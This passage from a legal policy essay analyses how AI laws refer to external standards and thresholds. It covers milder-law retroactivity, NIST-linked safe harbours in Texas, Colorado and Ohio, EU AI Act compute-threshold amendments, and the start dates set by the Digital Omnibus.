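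US due process gives that complaint some support. In *Texaco v. Short* (1982), the Supreme Court wrote that a legislature must generally publish a law and give people a reasonable opportunity to learn its terms and comply. The Indiana law in that case ended unused rights to minerals under other people's land, but gave owners two years to protect their rights. A dynamic reference that allows two days for a new laboratory test would be much harder to defend.

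European human rights law lets the accused benefit when a law becomes milder. According to Strasbourg Observers, the European Court of Human Rights first recognised this rule in *Scoppola v. Italy (no. 2)*. The court returned to it in its 2020 advisory opinion on the Kocharyan case, because prosecutors had charged the former president under a 2009 criminal code provision for acts in 2008.

The court told national judges to compare the old and new laws on the facts of the case rather than compare the two definitions in the abstract. Judges may not apply the new law if the accused's conduct did not meet every element of the offence under the law in force at the time, or if the new law would have more serious consequences for the accused. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) summarises the instruction as comparing the legal effects of both laws and applying the more lenient one.

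The German market abuse case is an example of such a comparison. The man's conduct was still an offence under the new law and the maximum fine had gone up, so he gained nothing from the change once the court had rejected the argument that there was a gap.

The US Constitution gives defendants no general right to benefit from a later, milder law. A federal statute preserves penalties that people incurred under a repealed act unless Congress provides otherwise. An American developer that broke a rule in 2028 could therefore still be punished in 2030, even if Congress had relaxed the rule by then.

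### Whether a milder edition counts

A technical standard can become milder without any vote in a legislature. Suppose a European country makes it a crime to release a model without following the current edition of Standard X. A developer tests its model in-house in 2028, when the standard requires testing by an outside laboratory. In 2029 a new edition drops that requirement, and the developer's trial begins in 2030.

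The developer has a good argument that the 2029 edition is a milder law. According to the 2020 opinion, the text a penal provision refers to becomes part of the offence, so a change in the text changes the offence. On these facts, the developer would be convicted under the old edition and acquitted under the new one. If the legislature had named the 2027 edition, the new one would have no legal effect and the developer could not rely on it.

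Prosecutors can answer that the standard changed only because the technology did. In-house tests may have improved by 2029, but skipping the laboratory in 2028 was still dangerous. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in *Clergeau* (2018). French prosecutors had accused exporters of falsely describing beef to obtain subsidies, and the EU later extended the subsidy to the kind of beef they had actually exported. The court held that France could still convict them, because the EU had extended the subsidy in response to conditions in the beef market and had not changed its view of false declarations.

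*Clergeau* is easier than the case of Standard X, since lying to obtain a subsidy was wrong under both sets of rules, while a developer that skipped a laboratory test did nothing else wrong. A court would probably need to know why the committee dropped the requirement. If the laboratories had never found anything that in-house testers missed, there would be little reason to punish the developer. If a new safeguard had replaced the laboratory test, the developer would have a weaker case, because it had used neither.

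Legislatures can try to settle the matter in advance by providing that the old edition still governs conduct from the period when it applied. Germany did this for market abuse in 2017, after the dispute over the missing day. The government argued that the German constitution does not require courts to apply the milder law, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which does, allows exceptions. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court left open whether the provision was valid.

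### Safe harbours tied to the latest version

When a document defines a defence instead of an offence, a revision can remove the defence. The Texas safe harbour for companies that find their own violations requires substantial compliance with the "most recent version" of the NIST profile or with another framework. It gives companies no time to adapt to a new version of the profile.

Suppose NIST publishes a new profile on Monday, and on Tuesday a company discovers a violation from the previous month. The company's programme fully matched the old profile but lacks two procedures that the new one adds. The statute does not specify whether the company must comply on the day of the violation, the day of the discovery or the day of the judgment. If it must comply on the day of the judgment, it could lose its defence even though its programme matched the profile in force when the violation occurred.

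The Texas law reduces this risk in three ways. The company needs only to comply substantially, it can rely on another framework, and the attorney general must give it 60 days to cure a violation before suing. A company that can fix the problem in that time may never need the defence, but one whose violation has already caused irreversible harm has more reason to worry about which version of the document applies.

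Colorado's SB 24-205 as enacted had the same weakness in a broader form. It used the "latest version" of NIST's main AI risk framework both to judge a company's risk programme and to define a defence for companies that found and cured their own violations. It also accepted other recognised frameworks and let the attorney general designate more. Colorado repealed the act before any company had to use these provisions.

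Revisions can reflect politics as well as technical progress. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Because Colorado's AI law referred to the "latest version" of that framework, such a revision could have changed which anti-discrimination programmes the state accepted, without a vote in Colorado.

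Ohio's 2018 data security law handles revisions better. A business that suffers a data breach has a defence to certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to one of several listed frameworks, including NIST's cybersecurity framework. When a framework's publisher issues a final revision, the business has one year from the publication date on the document to conform. NIST published version 2.0 on 26 February 2024, so an Ohio business that followed the earlier version had until 26 February 2025.

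The Ohio rule is simple to apply because drafts don't count and everyone can see the date the one-year period starts. But it gives the state no way to reject a bad revision, and a year may be too long if the new version fixes a serious security flaw. Those weaknesses matter less in a defence than in a penal law. In *Emery*, Ohio's supreme court refused to let a new edition of a drug book create a crime, but a new edition that only updates a defence doesn't change the underlying duty the legislature set.

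Texas could adopt the Ohio rule by adding one sentence to its AI law. A company would then know how long its existing programme would protect it, and the state would still move everyone to the new profile within a year.

### Who can move a compute threshold

The EU and California update the numbers in their AI laws in different ways. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when better algorithms let developers build powerful models with less computation.

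*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council, restates the procedure. The Commission's power to adopt amendments runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. After the Commission adopts an amendment, either institution has three months to block it and can extend that period by another three months. If both say early that they won't object, the amendment can take effect sooner. Revoking the power does not undo amendments already in force.

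This leaves the legislators with real control, but they have to act to use it. An amendment that neither institution supports enthusiastically can still become law if neither objects. The criticism of the daily copying argument in *Sharpnack* was similar, except that here one institution can stop a change alone, without a new law.

The threshold in California's SB 53 changes only if the legislature passes a bill, which normally takes effect the following January. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send the legislature any recommended updates. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell before training starts that a definition will cover them.

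The California route satisfies even the fixed-text view, because legislators vote on every number. It also gives developers months of warning. But a legislature can ignore good advice or take years to act on it. If training becomes much more efficient in the meantime, powerful models could fall below the threshold and no longer be covered by the law.

### A training run that crosses a new line

The difference matters most for a model already in training when the threshold falls. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so its developer expects to stay 10% below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Training takes 180 days at a steady 5 × 10²² operations a day. Suppose the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ after training has started, and neither Parliament nor the Council objects.

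| Day | Operations so far | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Training starts under the old line of 10²⁵ |
| 30 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | The Commission adopts the lower line and notifies Parliament and the Council |
| 100 | 5 × 10²⁴ | The run reaches the lower line, which is not yet law |
| 120 | 6 × 10²⁴ | The three months end and the lower line takes effect |
| 134 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | The developer's two weeks to notify the Commission end |
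| 180 | 9 × 10²⁴ | Training ends |

The Commission can't fine the developer for anything it failed to do before day 120, because until then its model was below the threshold. From day 120 the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, it must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

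Those duties are probably not retroactive, even though most of the computation came before the change, because they govern what the developer does with the model from then on. EU courts generally allow a new rule to apply to the future effects of a situation that began under the old one. The developer could argue that it had relied on the old number, but it had notice from the Act that the number might change.

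The remaining question is whether the developer had enough time. It learned of the lower compute threshold on day 30, but could not be sure until day 120 that the legislators would let it take effect. To stay below the threshold, the developer would have had to stop training by day 100, after about 8.3 trillion of the planned 15 trillion tokens. By day 120, stopping would not have helped, because a developer can't undo computation already used to train a model.

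Ninety days is probably enough to prepare for testing and reporting duties, but not to redesign the model. The notice would be much shorter if Parliament and the Council both approved the change within a week. The Commission could solve this by giving the amendment a later start date. Exempting every training run already in progress would be riskier, because developers that expected a lower threshold could hurry to start their largest runs before it took effect.

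California's definition would raise a similar issue because it covers developers that have already trained a frontier model as well as those that have started training one. But a developer there could follow the bill through the legislature and would usually know the new number months before it applied.

The Commission might also raise the threshold as computation becomes cheaper. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶ operations, a developer that had neglected its duties for a model at 2 × 10²⁵ might claim the benefit of the milder law. *Clergeau* would help the Commission reply that it had adjusted the number to newer technology and still considered the earlier neglect wrong. That reply would be weaker if the Commission had raised the number because models of that size had never been dangerous.

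### Start dates that wait for a standard

The EU also had to decide what to do about duties whose supporting documents did not yet exist. Under the original AI Act, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. By late 2025, most of the standards that would explain these rules were still missing.

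The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, tied the start of the duties to a Commission decision confirming that standards, common specifications or guidelines were available. The duties would apply to stand-alone systems six months after that decision and to AI in products twelve months after it. If no decision came, they would apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

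This dynamic reference determined when a duty began instead of what it required. If the Commission had issued its decision on 1 March 2027, providers of recruitment software would have had to comply from 1 September, three months before the final deadline. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed their start date. Providers would have had at least six months' notice, but they could not have known their start date until the decision came.

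The proposal also gave the Commission considerable influence over the date, because its own guidelines could count as sufficient support. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that two EU data protection bodies questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty. They also worried that delay would weaken the protection of fundamental rights while the technology developed quickly.

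Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates in their negotiating positions, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a provisional deal in May 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles's *AI Act: deal on simplification measures, ban on “nudifier” apps* (2026), the aims were to prevent legal uncertainty and have the necessary standards ready before the rules apply. The final regulation of 8 July keeps the Commission's two outer dates and drops the trigger. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products from 2 August 2028.

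In the final text, the European Parliament and Council say they delayed the rules because standards, specifications, guidance and the national supervisory authorities were late, and because keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs too far. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would otherwise have begun.

Fixed dates give better notice than the trigger, but they bring back the problem the trigger was meant to solve, because providers will have to comply in December 2027 even if the standards on accuracy or human oversight are still missing. Under a recital, the Commission is to have support ready in time, but the recital sets no consequence for failing to do so. The legislators could postpone the dates again, but repeated delays would make companies less likely to believe any date in the Act.

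The regulation also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, unless the design changes significantly. A recruitment system first sold on 1 December 2027 could stay on the market unchanged, while an identical rival launched on 3 December would have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities lose this protection on 2 August 2030.

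The grace period protects companies that relied on the old law, but it also rewards them for launching early and leaving a design unchanged. If a safety improvement would count as a significant change, companies would have a reason to avoid making it. The grace period may also have limited value for AI software that providers update often.

For machinery, the legislators planned for the kind of mismatch that caused the dispute in Germany. They moved machinery with AI components out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law by 2 August 2028, "to avoid a legal gap". Until standards under the machinery law cover AI, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards for the same presumption of conformity.

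### Comparing static, dynamic and hybrid references

A hybrid reference lets later editions become law, but only after a delay, an official review or both. Bremer describes one in the American toy safety law, which requires toys to meet a standard published by ASTM, a private organization. When ASTM revises the standard, it must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The revision becomes binding 180 days later unless the commission finds within 90 days that it does not improve safety. Toy makers therefore have at least 90 days' notice of what the law will require.

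The revision is adopted if the commission says nothing, much as Valium was banned in *Dougall* because the Washington pharmacy board said nothing. Toy makers get 180 days' warning, compared with thirty in that case, and the commission has a clear test to apply. But under the reasoning in *Consumers' Research*, a law would be safer if a private revision took effect only after an agency approved it. Another of the commission's statutes comes closer to this, because a new edition of the standard for swimming pool drain covers becomes law only if the commission finds it in the public interest and gives 30 days' notice.

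For AI, a good hybrid would combine agency approval with a published start date and keep the old edition in force until then. Approval would answer much of the delegation objection, and the delay would give developers time to change their tests. The agency would need enough staff to review each edition promptly, or the reference would become outdated as a static one does.

The scores in the table are for typical versions of each type. A static reference can score lower on notice if old copies disappear, and a dynamic one can score higher if its author announces changes well in advance.

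| Type | Examples | Notice | Legislative control | Currency | Risk of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | The US federal one-edition rule; Pennsylvania's repaired impairment law | Strong: one text applies until the law changes | Strong: a lawmaker or agency adopts each edition | Weak: old requirements can last for decades | Medium: the text survives withdrawal, but start dates may not match |
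| Dynamic | The Texas safe harbour | Weak: the content can change overnight | Weak: a revision counts unless the legislature steps in | Strong: the newest edition always applies | High: the author may withdraw the document or allow no transition |
| Hybrid | The toy safety law; Ohio's one-year rule | Strong: people have a known period to adapt | Medium with agency review, as for toys; weak without it, as in Ohio | Medium: revisions apply after months instead of years | Low if the old edition applies until the new one starts |
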